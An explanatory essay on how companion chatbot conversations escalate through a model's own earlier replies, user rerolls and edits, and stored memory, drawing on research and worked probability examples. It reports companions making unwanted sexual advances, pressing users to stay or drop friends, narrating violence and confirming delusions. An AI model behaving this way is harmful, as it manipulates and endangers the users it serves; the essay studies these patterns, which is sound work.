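# How companion chatbot conversations escalate: rerolls, memory and the model's own earlier replies

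## What is a long companion conversation made of, and what counts as escalation?

A companion chatbot is one that people use as a friend, a romantic partner or a character in a role-play. Some apps are built for this. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user one companion to customise, while Character.AI and Chai host millions of characters that users write for one another. People also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT this way, and much of the best evidence on long conversations comes from those assistants rather than the dedicated apps.

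Over a long conversation, a companion chatbot can become more possessive, sexual, threatening or delusional than it was at the start, even if nobody changes the software. Three mechanisms can push a conversation in this direction: the model builds on its own earlier replies, users ask for several versions of a reply and keep the most intense one, and stored memories carry the result into the next session. All three change the text that the model reads before it writes a reply.

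### How the model produces one reply

Companion chatbots today usually run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, emojis), the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The essay concerns raw models, before the extra training that companies use to make chatbots polite and safe. That training changes which replies are likely, but the software still draws them token by token.

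The software draws each reply afresh, so the model is less committed to what it has "said" than a person would be. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the player's yes-or-no questions and, when the player gives up, names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Several continuations were consistent with the text so far, and the chatbot had never settled on one object. On this account, a companion chatbot's jealous reply doesn't reflect any settled jealousy either, and regenerating it may produce a reply with no jealousy in it.

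The model doesn't retain the conversation between requests either. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". For a second message to make sense, the app has to send the first one again, along with the model's reply. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier text as input on every turn.

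Ronacher (2025) points out that each request grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the total text sent grows with the square of that number. If every turn (one user message and the reply to it) adds 200 tokens, the hundredth request contains about 20,000 tokens and all hundred together contain about a million. By the hundredth request, the companion's first reply has been sent back into the model 99 times.

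### What goes into the context

The context is everything the model reads before it writes its next reply. SillyTavern is a role-play program that lets users inspect and rearrange this text. Its manual page *Prompts* lists the usual parts, which include general instructions, a definition of the character, a definition of the person the user is playing, background on the fictional world, summaries of earlier conversation, the previous messages and the user's new message. Sometimes a last instruction follows the new message.

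The character description tells the model whom to play. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the creator of a Character.AI character must supply only a name and a greeting, and may add a tagline, a description and a definition. The greeting usually opens the chat, so the first "reply" in the context is often one that a person wrote. Some descriptions are intense from the start. The creator of one popular character wrote, "Will kill for you. Clingy. Likes holding you close." If a companion with that description sounds possessive in its first reply, it has followed its instructions, and anyone looking for escalation has to measure it from that level.

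A context also has a maximum length, called the context window, and when a chat outgrows it, the app must drop or summarise something. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for people who build models for the Chai app, gives a default window of only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The character's persona, which Chai calls "memory" although it is unrelated to memories carried between sessions, always stays in the window and takes up at most half of it. The author's example conversation disappears from the top as the real chat grows. Windows elsewhere are far larger. OpenAI gives 128,000 tokens for one of its 2024 models, enough for about 640 turns of the size above. What the app drops first still matters in a chat that runs for months. If it drops the oldest messages, a calm opening leaves the context before a heated last hour does.

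The character description only partly controls a long chat, even though it stays in the prompt throughout. SillyTavern's manual warns that changing the main instructions has a limited effect once a conversation has some history, because the model takes its style from the messages already there. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that the opening description is necessarily brief and that the conversation extends or overwrites it. The manual offers practical advice and the essay makes a conceptual argument, but neither estimates the size of the effect.

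### Where the three mechanisms enter

All of this fits into one expression, in which the vertical bar means "given":

p(reply | character description, memories, all earlier messages)

The app draws one reply from this distribution and shows it to the user. "All earlier messages" includes the companion's own replies, which make up roughly half of the total. Self-conditioning is the influence of those replies on the next one.

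A reroll is a request for another version of the same reply; apps call it swipe, retry or regenerate. It doesn't change the text to the right of the bar, so the new reply is drawn from the same distribution. Once the user keeps one of the results, it becomes an earlier message and starts to shape later ones. Rerolling can de-escalate a conversation as well as escalate it. SillyTavern advises users to regenerate any reply they dislike and says this helps the AI "learn" what they want. The model itself stays the same, but the disliked reply is left out of the text it reads next.

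The remaining component is persistent memory. The app stores facts or summaries outside the conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. For example, ChatGPT uses relevant information from past chats when OpenAI's "Reference chat history" setting is on.

The user's messages are also to the right of the bar in the expression, so they could account for anything the three mechanisms might explain. A user whose messages grow more heated would get increasingly heated replies even if the model's own earlier replies had no influence on it. A chat log in which both sides become more heated together is therefore weak evidence for self-conditioning.

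### An invented exchange

In this invented exchange, a user returns after a weekend away and writes, "Hi, I'm back. I was at my sister's." The companion, whose character description calls it warm and a little shy, replies, "I missed you! How was it?" The user writes, "Lovely. A friend of hers came over and we cooked all Saturday."

The next reply could be neutral: "That sounds like a good Saturday. What did you make?" It could also be jealous: "A friend? You never mentioned a friend. I spent the whole weekend waiting for you." Both are plausible continuations, because either a contented partner or a jealous one would write "I missed you." Shanahan and colleagues note that the love triangle is a familiar trope in models' training text, so a suitably prompted chatbot will start to play the rejected lover. Suppose the model produces the jealous version one time in twenty.

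Most users would then get the question about the cooking and never learn that the other reply was possible. For a user who gets the reproach, the next turn's context contains a companion who resents being left alone, and probably the user's apology, because people tend to answer a reproach. A user who likes drama might have rerolled until the reproach appeared. An app with persistent memory might store a line such as "gets jealous when the user sees friends", which would still be in the context next weekend.

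When a chatbot's replies re-enter the context, they form a feedback loop because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. If one reply is unusually intense, the extra intensity fades over later turns when each reply passes on only part of it, but grows when each reply amplifies it.

### The dimensions of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a behaviour over successive turns. The term is only meaningful if we specify which behaviour, and five kinds matter most for companion chatbots. The examples in the table are illustrations, not quotations from real chats.

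| Dimension | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | "I like talking to you." | Sexual advances that go on after the user has refused |
| Control | "I missed you." | Demands that the user stay in the chat or give up friends |
| Threat | Sulking, irritation | Threats to hurt the user, somebody else or the companion's own character |
| Claims of sentience | "I'm so happy for you." | Claims to have a body, to suffer or to be trapped |
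| False beliefs | Letting a doubtful claim pass | Confirming a delusion and adding to it |

The high ends of these scales draw on *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which sorted harmful Replika messages into thirteen kinds. Its definition of sexual misconduct depends largely on whether the user explicitly expresses discomfort, refuses or asks the chatbot to stop, though it also covers sexual talk that involves minors. Relying on the user's reaction is sensible for companions, since adults may want explicit talk, and it means the same sentence can be harmless in one chat and serious in another.

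The table departs from their scheme in two places. They class a companion's jealousy about the user's human relationships as manipulation and its clinginess as control, but the table puts both on one scale because the two seem similar in practice. They also put a companion's false claims about itself ("I don't feel like an AI anymore") in the same category as false claims about the world. The table separates these because a companion can endorse a user's conspiracy theory with growing enthusiasm without ever pretending to be alive, and the reverse also happens.

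Escalation is a pattern across a sequence of messages, while a category describes the content of a single message. One reproach about the sister's friend, followed by ten amiable turns about recipes, is a spike. Identifying escalation requires a starting level, several later measurements on the same dimension, and a rise that lasts longer than random variation between sampled replies would explain. The dimensions have no common unit, so a companion that grows more affectionate and less controlling has not clearly escalated or de-escalated overall. Drift is the broader term for any gradual change in the model's behaviour over a conversation. For example, a companion that turns bland and forgets its character has drifted without escalating.

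### Fiction, unwanted escalation and a change of subject

Many conversations get darker because the user wants them to. Someone who picks a mafia romance and writes their own character into danger has asked for threat and possessiveness, and a companion that stayed mild would be failing at the task. This is escalation, since the intensity rises, but calling it that doesn't imply that anything went wrong. The user who wanted to talk about a weekend at her sister's, however, got a jealous scene she hadn't asked for.

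A change of topic can look like either case. If the user moves from cooking to a murder trial in the news, words like "kill" and "knife" become more frequent, though the companion threatens nobody. Talking about grief or an ex can have a similar effect. Counting alarming words would wrongly show a rise in threat here. Judging what the companion is doing to the user, or urging the user to do, avoids this error.

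Requested and unrequested escalation are harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues divide harmful exchanges by whether the user or the AI started the harmful behaviour, and by whether the AI took part directly or merely encouraged it. Their own examples show how quickly the question of who started it gets complicated. In one, a user opened a role-play with the stage direction of falling to the ground, and Replika responded by narrating a shooting. The user had asked for fiction but not for a shooting, as their shocked reply showed. In another, Replika's character walked in with beer and cocaine, and the user's character then overdosed and died. Within a few lines, Replika had introduced the drugs and the user had escalated the scene.

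Users can also like where a conversation is heading but object to how quickly it gets there. Kieserman and colleagues paraphrase a Character.AI user who wanted a character to fall in love, but not right away; the character had proposed immediately after one compliment. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a user may coax a chatbot into a new role "deliberately or unwittingly", so it isn't always clear whether the user asked for the change.

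A single transcript rarely shows whether the user or the model caused the escalation, partly because it leaves out much of the context. The request for a possessive lover may be in the character description or in a memory from last month. If the user rerolled six times to get the jealous reply, an ordinary saved chat may contain only the seventh version, which looks just like a first reply. If the user edited the companion's earlier messages, as SillyTavern allows, the transcript may attribute words to the model that it never produced.

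The user's reaction is also an imperfect guide. "Stop it" can be a real refusal or a line in the scene, and playing along can mean enjoyment, curiosity or reluctance to upset a companion that has just claimed to be hurt. People also mix role-play and companionship in the same chat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* that companion-like talk on Character.AI can arise within role-play, as part of the story rather than to maintain a relationship.

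Access to the complete context would help with part of this. A researcher could run the model on it a hundred times and count the jealous replies. If there were ninety, that would mean the context made jealousy the normal continuation, and the researcher could look for what in it was responsible. If there were five, that would point to chance, or to a user who rerolled until they got one. The researcher couldn't tell from either count whether the user wanted a jealous reply, and would need to see the discarded versions or ask the user.

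## How do a model's own earlier replies shape the next one?

In the invented exchange, the companion had about a one-in-twenty chance of reproaching the user for spending Saturday with her sister's friend. Once that reproach is in the context, another becomes more likely, because the model learned to predict how texts continue, and texts tend to go on as they began.

### Why a text predictor continues the pattern

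Language models learn from novels, scripts, forum threads and other text, and in most of it people behave consistently. A character who sulks on page ten will probably sulk again by page twenty. Training rewards better predictions, and a model predicts page twenty better if it takes the first sulk into account.

The same ability lets people teach a model a task without retraining it. If a prompt contains three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the model will usually continue in French. Researchers call this in-context learning and the sample pairs few-shot examples. A companion's earlier replies can also act as few-shot examples, even though nobody intended them to. If the companion has reproached the user all three times they mentioned a friend, it is likely to do so again the fourth time. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in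 Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes models copying their own previous responses in this way during tasks such as finding a route through a maze.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference one reply could make. Suppose the conversation so far fits two kinds of character. There is a 90% chance that the companion is an easygoing partner, who reproaches the user in 1% of replies, and a 10% chance that it is a possessive one, who does so in 40%. The overall chance of a reproach is then

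0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049

or about one in twenty. Most of that comes from the possessive character, so a reproach is strong evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the chance that the companion is possessive rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that the next reply contains a reproach rises to 33%. After a second reproach the chance is close to 40%. It stays there, because hardly any doubt remains about which character is speaking.

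Calm replies have the opposite effect. After ten replies without a reproach, the possessive character is very unlikely, and a reproach then raises the chance of another from 1% to only 2%. On these assumptions, a reproach raises the chance of another far more at the start of a relationship than after a long, pleasant chat.

Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, and they don't have to treat a character as fixed. Characters in fiction change, so an outburst after ten pleasant scenes could mark a turn in the plot. The example also explains only why reproaches become more frequent, since none is harsher than the first. For them to get harsher, the model would have to continue a trend of rising harshness and not just match the earlier level, which it might do if the chat reads like a story in which jealousy builds.

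### Repetition that strengthens itself

Older language models often fell into a crude version of this loop, repeating one sentence word for word. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model continues an article about a lunar crater. After a sensible start, it states the crater's location over and over.

To find out why, the researchers repeated a sentence up to 100 times and fed the text to a model with 750 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by today's standards. They then compared the probability of each word in the repeats with its probability the first time. For instance, "oranges" isn't an especially likely word after "I love", but it becomes likely if "I love oranges" has already appeared. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. With further repeats, the probabilities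 rose almost without interruption until they levelled off.

This happened with sentences from books and Wikipedia, and even with strings of random words. Sentences that started out more probable became more probable faster. A model's own output is therefore especially prone to repetition, since a model mostly writes sentences to which it already assigns a high probability.

The model is unlikely to have learned to loop from its training text, because only 0.02% of the sentences in it were immediate repeats. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time. The loops arose when the software always chose the most probable next word. Drawing words at random, as chatbots usually do, makes loops less likely. Xu and colleagues also reduced them by training the model on repetitive text with a penalty for continuing the repetition, so the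 tendency isn't a fixed property of language models.

A companion that repeated one sentence forever would be tedious but harmless. The result still matters here because it shows the feedback loop running without anyone else adding text. The effect also reaches a ceiling, much as it does in the made-up numbers above.

### Is it the content of the replies or just their length?

Chatbots can also get worse over a long conversation because there is more text to process. To show that the earlier replies are responsible, an experiment has to change their content while keeping the chat the same length.

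Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

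Next, they replaced the models' answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not in themselves lower the score.

Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after a flawless history of 100 turns but still made more mistakes after a flawed one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same cause as in-context learning, since in both cases the model produces the most likely continuation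 of its context, and wrong sums in the context make another wrong sum more likely.

They looked for similar failures in less artificial settings, using annotated logs of AI agents that had failed at their tasks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of failures on a benchmark of general questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household chores. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a single step was a mistake.

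Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were an exception. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they seem to have worked out each step afresh. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, weakens the tendency to continue the text.

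Reasoning probably wouldn't protect a companion chatbot as well. A model can recalculate a sum from the dictionary, but only the conversation and the character description determine whether a character is jealous. A model reasoning carefully about how to stay in character would have to consult what the character has already said, including the reproaches.

### Inherited errors in real conversations

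In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in 350 real conversations with ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants, each five to ten turns long. Four models answered the users' messages again, once with the full history and once with each of four shorter contexts. GPT-5 then compared the replies for quality and for how well they kept to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each shorter context as with the full history, meaning that they did better, showed no clear difference or fell only slightly behind.

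| What the model read before the new message | About as good at keeping to the topic | About as good in quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous turn | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

More than a third of users' messages (36.4%) made sense on their own, so the model often did not need the full text of its earlier replies. Long replies in the context sometimes led a model to repeat earlier material when the user had asked something new. Removing the replies entirely did more harm, since users often refer back to them, so summaries look like a less harmful solution.

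Huang and colleagues then counted how often earlier replies made later ones worse. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 of the ChatGPT conversations. They told it to flag a reply only if something from an earlier one had made it clearly worse, not for ordinary continuity. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), from 59 of the 150 conversations. GPT-5.2 was reasoning before it answered, so reasoning doesn't prevent the problem in ordinary use.

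The largest category, with 39 cases, is also the one that most resembles a companion stuck in a scene. In these cases the model kept following a story, an assumption or a plan from an earlier reply although the user's latest message called for something else. Another 30 replies reused faulty code, and 27 repeated a false statement. Only six carried over a style of reasoning, and one misused a formula. (These add up to 103, one fewer than the reported total.)

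In an example from one of the smaller models, a false statement persisted from one reply to the next. A user asked for a research paper on novels with child narrators, and the model included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which are both narrated by adults. On the next turn the user asked for an abstract and pasted in an essay that mentioned neither book, but the model's abstract still included *The Bell Jar*.

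### The filler test

Huang and colleagues tested whether a long history alone could have confused GPT-5.2, whatever the earlier replies said. They took the 96 flagged turns in the three largest categories and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, leaving the user's messages unchanged. The new text was passages from Wikipedia, or random Python code where the original problem was faulty code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the same judge flagged none of the new replies.

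This rules out length alone as the explanation, because the problems disappeared even though the contexts were as long as before. The user's messages are also an unlikely cause, because they hadn't changed.

However, the changed history does not explain the whole fall from 96 to zero. A model's replies vary between attempts, and these 96 turns were chosen because something had gone wrong in them, so some would have come out fine on a second attempt with the original history. Huang and colleagues describe no such second attempt, so the number is unknown.

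Chance can't easily explain the whole drop, though. The judge had flagged about 13% of all 729 replies in these three categories. Turns that have gone wrong once should be at least as likely to go wrong again as the average turn, so a second attempt with the original history should have produced a dozen or more flagged replies. That number could be as high as nearly all 96, so we don't know the size of the effect.

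Another difficulty is that Huang and colleagues don't say whether the judge read the original replies or the filler when deciding if a problem came from an earlier reply. If it read the filler, it could have missed a repeated error because the source was no longer there. Part of the drop would then follow from how an inherited error is defined.

Two further results don't depend on a judge deciding where an error came from. Huang and colleagues also gave models school maths problems in instalments and marked the final answers against the known solutions. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the models' earlier replies. Removing replies also shortens the context, though, which may explain some of the recovery.

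Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, also revealed tasks in instalments, so that the model, Qwen3-8B, gave provisional replies before it had all the information. They then replaced each provisional reply with a neutral acknowledgement of equal length, left everything else unchanged, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. The replacement brought these probabilities closer to those it produced when it received the whole task in one message. This is the cleanest evidence here that the content of earlier replies influences later ones, because the comparison doesn't depend on randomly sampled answers or a judge, but it comes from one fairly small model.

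### The replies needn't be the model's own

In several of these experiments, the model hadn't written the "earlier replies". Sinha and colleagues generated the replies artificially, and many of those in Huang and colleagues' main comparison came from GPT-4. The model has only the context to go by, so it can't reliably recognise words that someone else put there. In one run of the filler test, GPT-5.2 apologised for the Wikipedia passages, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

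In companion apps, the greeting written by a character's creator can set the pattern for later replies just as a generated reply can, and so can a message the user has edited. A user who rewrites one mild reply into a passionate declaration gives the model an example to follow.

A chatbot's earlier replies can also influence a separate model that reads the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a second model reads the chat and works out what the user wants. When this model could read the assistant's replies, accuracy on two of three tasks fell below the level reached without its help. Instructing it to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. Telling a chatbot to "forget what you said before" may likewise only partly work while the old replies are still in the context.

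A model's earlier replies might influence the next one through attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token feeds into the prediction of the next token. Wan and colleagues measured these weights and found that as their agents' conversations grew longer, the share of attention on the model's own previous responses rose, the share on the user's side stayed about the same, and the share on the standing instructions fell.

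This fits SillyTavern's warning that new instructions have little effect once a chat has a history, but attention weights alone don't prove that the old replies caused the behaviour. The effect on performance also varied between models. Averaged across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 with the whole history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds, while GPT-4o-mini scored 64.6 and 66.0.

### From wrong answers to jealous replies

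These experiments tested sums, code, facts and agents' tasks, so their findings may not apply to intimacy. Researchers can measure a rising error rate in running totals because each total is either right or wrong. A jealous reply isn't an error in that sense, and some users have asked for one. Self-conditioning also helps a companion seem like the same person from one message to the next, and losing that consistency would make it tiresome in a different way.

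The selection of conversations matters too. Huang and colleagues discarded chats that an automatic classifier rated as toxic, which probably removed most of the hostile exchanges. They also stopped at ten turns, and companion chats may run much longer.

Safety training could make companions behave differently from the models in these tests. Developers train chatbots to avoid threats and unwanted sexual advances, and this training may make the reply after an outburst polite again. The training could equally have less effect once the character has already made threats or unwanted advances. The experiments with sums and code don't show which is more likely.

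They also provide little evidence about whether replies grow more intense. In Sinha and colleagues' task, errors became more frequent, but the experiment didn't measure whether they became larger. The closest thing to amplification is a single example that Huang and colleagues chose as an illustration. A small model, asked to design recipe-storage software, wrote about 30 suggestions beginning with "Also" in its reasoning, then more than 50 two turns later. Endearments or accusations might multiply in a similar way, but we can't tell how often from one hand-picked example.

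The experiments described so far show that the content of a model's earlier replies can change its later ones. It is therefore reasonable to expect some carry-over in a companion, where carry-over is the share of one reply's unusual intensity that passes into the model's typical next reply. None of them planted a jealous, sexual or hostile reply and measured the one that followed, so they don't provide a figure for that share. Studies of delusional chats estimate from logs how far a chatbot's messages influence its later ones.

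Two versions of the invented exchange could be used to measure the effect of an earlier reply. In one, the companion asks what the user cooked on Saturday. In the other, it complains that it spent the whole weekend waiting for her. In both, she answers, "I'm making soup tonight." If the model then produced a reproach in 3 out of 100 draws in the first version and in 30 out of 100 in the second, the earlier reply would have to be the cause, because everything else in the context is identical.

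A real user probably wouldn't answer both in the same way. After the complaint she might write, "Sorry, I should have texted you." By apologizing, she accepts that the companion had a right to be hurt and gives the model more evidence that this is a story about a neglected partner. The complaint now affects the next reply both directly and through her apology. Deleting the complaint from the context would remove only the direct effect. The apology would remain, and the model would likely still write a companion who had something to forgive.

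## What changes when the user rerolls and keeps the most intense reply?

In the invented exchange, where one reply in twenty is jealous, a user who wants drama can reroll until the companion reproaches her for spending Saturday with her sister's friend, and continue from there. Every later reply then builds on one the model rarely produces.

### How apps offer rerolls and edits

On Character.AI, users swipe to get another version of a reply. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported in March that the company, citing infrastructure costs, would cap swipes for free users but not for paying subscribers. Free users who reach the cap can spend Charms, the app's currency, to continue. Users objected that swiping was too central to the chat to restrict. They also disagreed about the size of the cap, and nobody had confirmed the widely repeated figure of ten.

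SillyTavern gives users far more control over the conversation. According to *Chatting*, another page of its manual, they can swipe for a different reply, edit or delete any message, or hide a message from the model. They can also start a branch, which lets them follow one version of the story and later go back to try another. With some models, a panel shows which other words the model might have used at each point in its latest reply. If the user picks one, the software regenerates the rest from there. Suppose the companion's reply began, "That sounds like a good Saturday." If the user replaced "That" with "A", the new reply might begin, "A friend? You never mentioned a friend."

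Rerolls work differently in some smaller apps. In astrsk's *Session Play*, users can reroll any message in the history, and Caveduck lets users return to the previous version if the new one is worse. According to *Chat Menu Guide*, the help page of an app that charges for replies in a currency called Cones, users can say what direction they want a new response to take. A new response costs as much as an ordinary message, but editing the character's reply is free, so users can write a passionate declaration for their companion without paying. The edited text then becomes part of the later context.

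### The rejected versions disappear

When the user sends her next message, the model normally receives only the version of its last reply that she kept. Chatbot Manager's *Preload Swipes* describes an extension, apparently for Character.AI, that generates up to five versions of each reply in the background so that users can flick through them without waiting. The server automatically selects the newest version, and the extension then switches the selection to the one on the user's screen. A known fault is that if the user sends a message before the switch, the character may respond as if it had said something other than what was on the screen.

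Rerolling an older message can also remove every message that came after it. Cloudscape, a set of general software design guidelines, recommends this to keep the context consistent.

Suppose a user tells her companion some news about a friend and generates twenty replies. Nineteen are friendly and one is a reproach, which she keeps. She knows it was an exception, but the model's next context includes the reproach without the other nineteen replies, just as if it had been the only one generated. All twenty would suggest an easygoing companion with an occasional bad mood, but the reproach alone looks like the companion's normal behaviour, and the model continues accordingly.

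Once the user keeps a reproachful reply, the next reproach is easier to get. In the made-up example with an easygoing and a possessive character, the chance of a reproach rose from about 5% to 33% after the first one and to nearly 40% after the second. A user who wanted a reproach every time would need about twenty versions on average for the first, three for the second, and two or three for each one after that. If she then stopped rerolling, she would still get a reproach in more than a third of replies.

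A rejected reply can still have an effect if the app has already used it to update something outside the chat. In *Making Bad Outputs Recoverable*, the developer of a character app warns that a reply may have changed the character's memory or its relationship with the user before the user rejects it, and that the change can persist unless the app restores the earlier state. The app with the Cones deals with a similar problem by reverting its "affection data" along with the messages when users rewind a chat.

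### How far a few rerolls can go

If a certain kind of reply has probability *p*, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* versions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reply that occurs 2% of the time has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten versions, and a 45% chance in thirty. So even a very patient user will probably not find it at a given point in the chat. The jealous reply in the invented exchange is more likely, with a 40% chance of appearing in ten versions.

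Many users probably look at a few versions and keep the one they like best, without having a particular reply in mind. We can model the effect on intensity by scoring every possible reply on one dimension of escalation, such as jealousy, and assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and about two-thirds of replies fall within one standard deviation of the average. The table shows the average score of the most intense version.

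| Versions compared | Standard deviations above the average reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

A user who keeps the most intense of three replies typically gets one more intense than about 80% of what the model would produce. Seven more rerolls add less than the first two did. On a single turn, then, rerolling has a fairly modest effect unless the user wants something specific and is willing to keep rerolling until it appears.

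### Adding carry-over

The effect can become much larger when each choice also shifts the replies that follow. The calculation below is an illustrative model with assumed values, and no one has fitted it to real chats.

Let zero stand for the companion's average intensity at the start, and measure everything in standard deviations from there. Let *s* be the boost that the user gets from choosing among versions, which is 0.85 for the best of three. Let *c* be the carry-over, so that if the user keeps a reply with intensity 2 and *c* is 0.5, the versions on the next turn will have an average intensity of 1. On average, then,

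kept reply = c × previous kept reply + s

On the first turn the user keeps a reply at *s*. On the second, the versions centre on *cs*, and the user again keeps one that is *s* above the centre. If this continues and *c* is less than 1, the kept replies approach a ceiling of

s / (1 − c)

When the user keeps the most intense of three replies, that ceiling is 0.85 with no carry-over, 1.7 when *c* is 0.5 and 4.2 when *c* is 0.8. When *c* is 1 there is no ceiling, and the intensity rises by 0.85 on every turn. The next table shows what happens when a user does this for twenty turns and then accepts the first reply on each turn after that.

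| Carry-over | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 20 | 1 turn after stopping | 5 turns after | 10 turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.84 | 4.18 | 3.35 | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 4.23 | 16.93 | 16.93 | 16.93 | 16.93 |

In the row for 0.8, the user reaches an intensity of 4.2 without ever comparing more than three versions of a reply per turn, because each choice shifts the range from which the next three come. At the start of the chat, only about one reply in 75,000 would have had an intensity of 4.2 or more, so she would have had to compare tens of thousands of versions to find one in a single turn.

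Carry-over also matters more than the number of versions the user compares. Comparing ten versions instead of three less than doubles the ceiling, whereas raising the carry-over from 0 to 0.8 multiplies it by five. A cap on swipes might therefore do little to prevent escalation. If Character.AI's cap were ten a day, a free user could still compare three versions on five turns, since each comparison takes two swipes. With a carry-over of 0.8, that would reach 2.84.

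The upward trend comes from the user's repeated choices, since carry-over by itself doesn't push a conversation in any particular direction. If the user never rerolls, *s* is zero, and a companion that happens to produce an intense reply stays somewhat more intense for a few turns before returning to normal. It also has unusually calm spells. Stronger carry-over makes both kinds of spell last longer, but they balance out over a long chat.

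After the user stops rerolling, the extra intensity shrinks each turn to a fraction *c*, the carry-over, of its previous value. With a carry-over of 0.5, almost none remains after five turns. With 0.8, about a third remains after five turns and a tenth after ten. For a while, a user who has lost interest in the drama, or who just wants to talk about her day, typically gets first replies that would have been unusually intense at the start of the chat. If she saved the transcript then, the latest replies would show no trace of selection, because she accepted the first version each time.

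### What the calculation assumes

In the simplified model, only the last reply influences the next one, but a real chatbot uses every reply still in its context. A pattern built up over twenty turns would therefore probably fade more slowly than in the table, and a first outburst after a long calm history might fade faster.

The arithmetic also uses the same carry-over at every level of intensity, which is unlikely to be accurate. In the example with the two characters, the first reproach made far more difference than later ones. Safety training may also tone down the most extreme replies, and an app's filters may block them. For these reasons, the bottom row of the table shows only that the arithmetic puts no limit on the rise if each reply passes on all of its intensity, and it isn't a forecast.

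The spread between versions might also change. Picking the most intense version only raises the intensity if the versions differ, so the boost shrinks if a companion has become so reliably jealous that all three are about equally jealous.

The calculation doesn't include the user's messages. In practice, they would probably strengthen the effect, since someone who has just picked a jealous reply will usually respond to the jealousy.

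Finally, the calculation assumes that the user always prefers the most intense reply. Real users also reroll because a reply is dull, repetitive, too short or out of character. If scores for how much a user likes a reply also follow a bell curve, the boost in intensity is *s* multiplied by the correlation between liking and intensity. With a weak correlation of 0.2, users who keep the reply they like most out of three raise the intensity by only 0.17 per turn. But a carry-over of 0.8 would eventually raise this to 0.85, the same boost as deliberately choosing the most intense of three with no carry-over. Users may therefore escalate a conversation without meaning to, because they find the more emotional replies slightly better written.

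If a developer trained the model on the replies that users keep, the average reply would also shift, even for people who never reroll.

The limits on rerolls don't apply to edits, because a user who rewrites a reply can make it as intense as she likes, however unlikely the model was to produce it. Asking for a new version in a particular direction also loosens those limits, though less, because the request changes what the model is likely to write. If an edited reply affects the next one as strongly as a generated reply would, a single edit can intensify the conversation as much as many rounds of selection.

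### When users choose milder replies

When a user tends to prefer less intense replies, the same arithmetic makes a companion calmer. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied people who tried something similar. They analysed 77 social media posts about discriminatory remarks by AI companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had all tried to correct such remarks.

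Six of the 20 users had backtracked, meaning they deleted the chat from the offensive remark onwards or from the very beginning. Six had regenerated or rewritten the reply, for example by making the companion apologise. One of these users explained that a rewritten reply gives the companion a good example, which it gradually learns to imitate. This would make sense if the model treats edited replies as few-shot examples.

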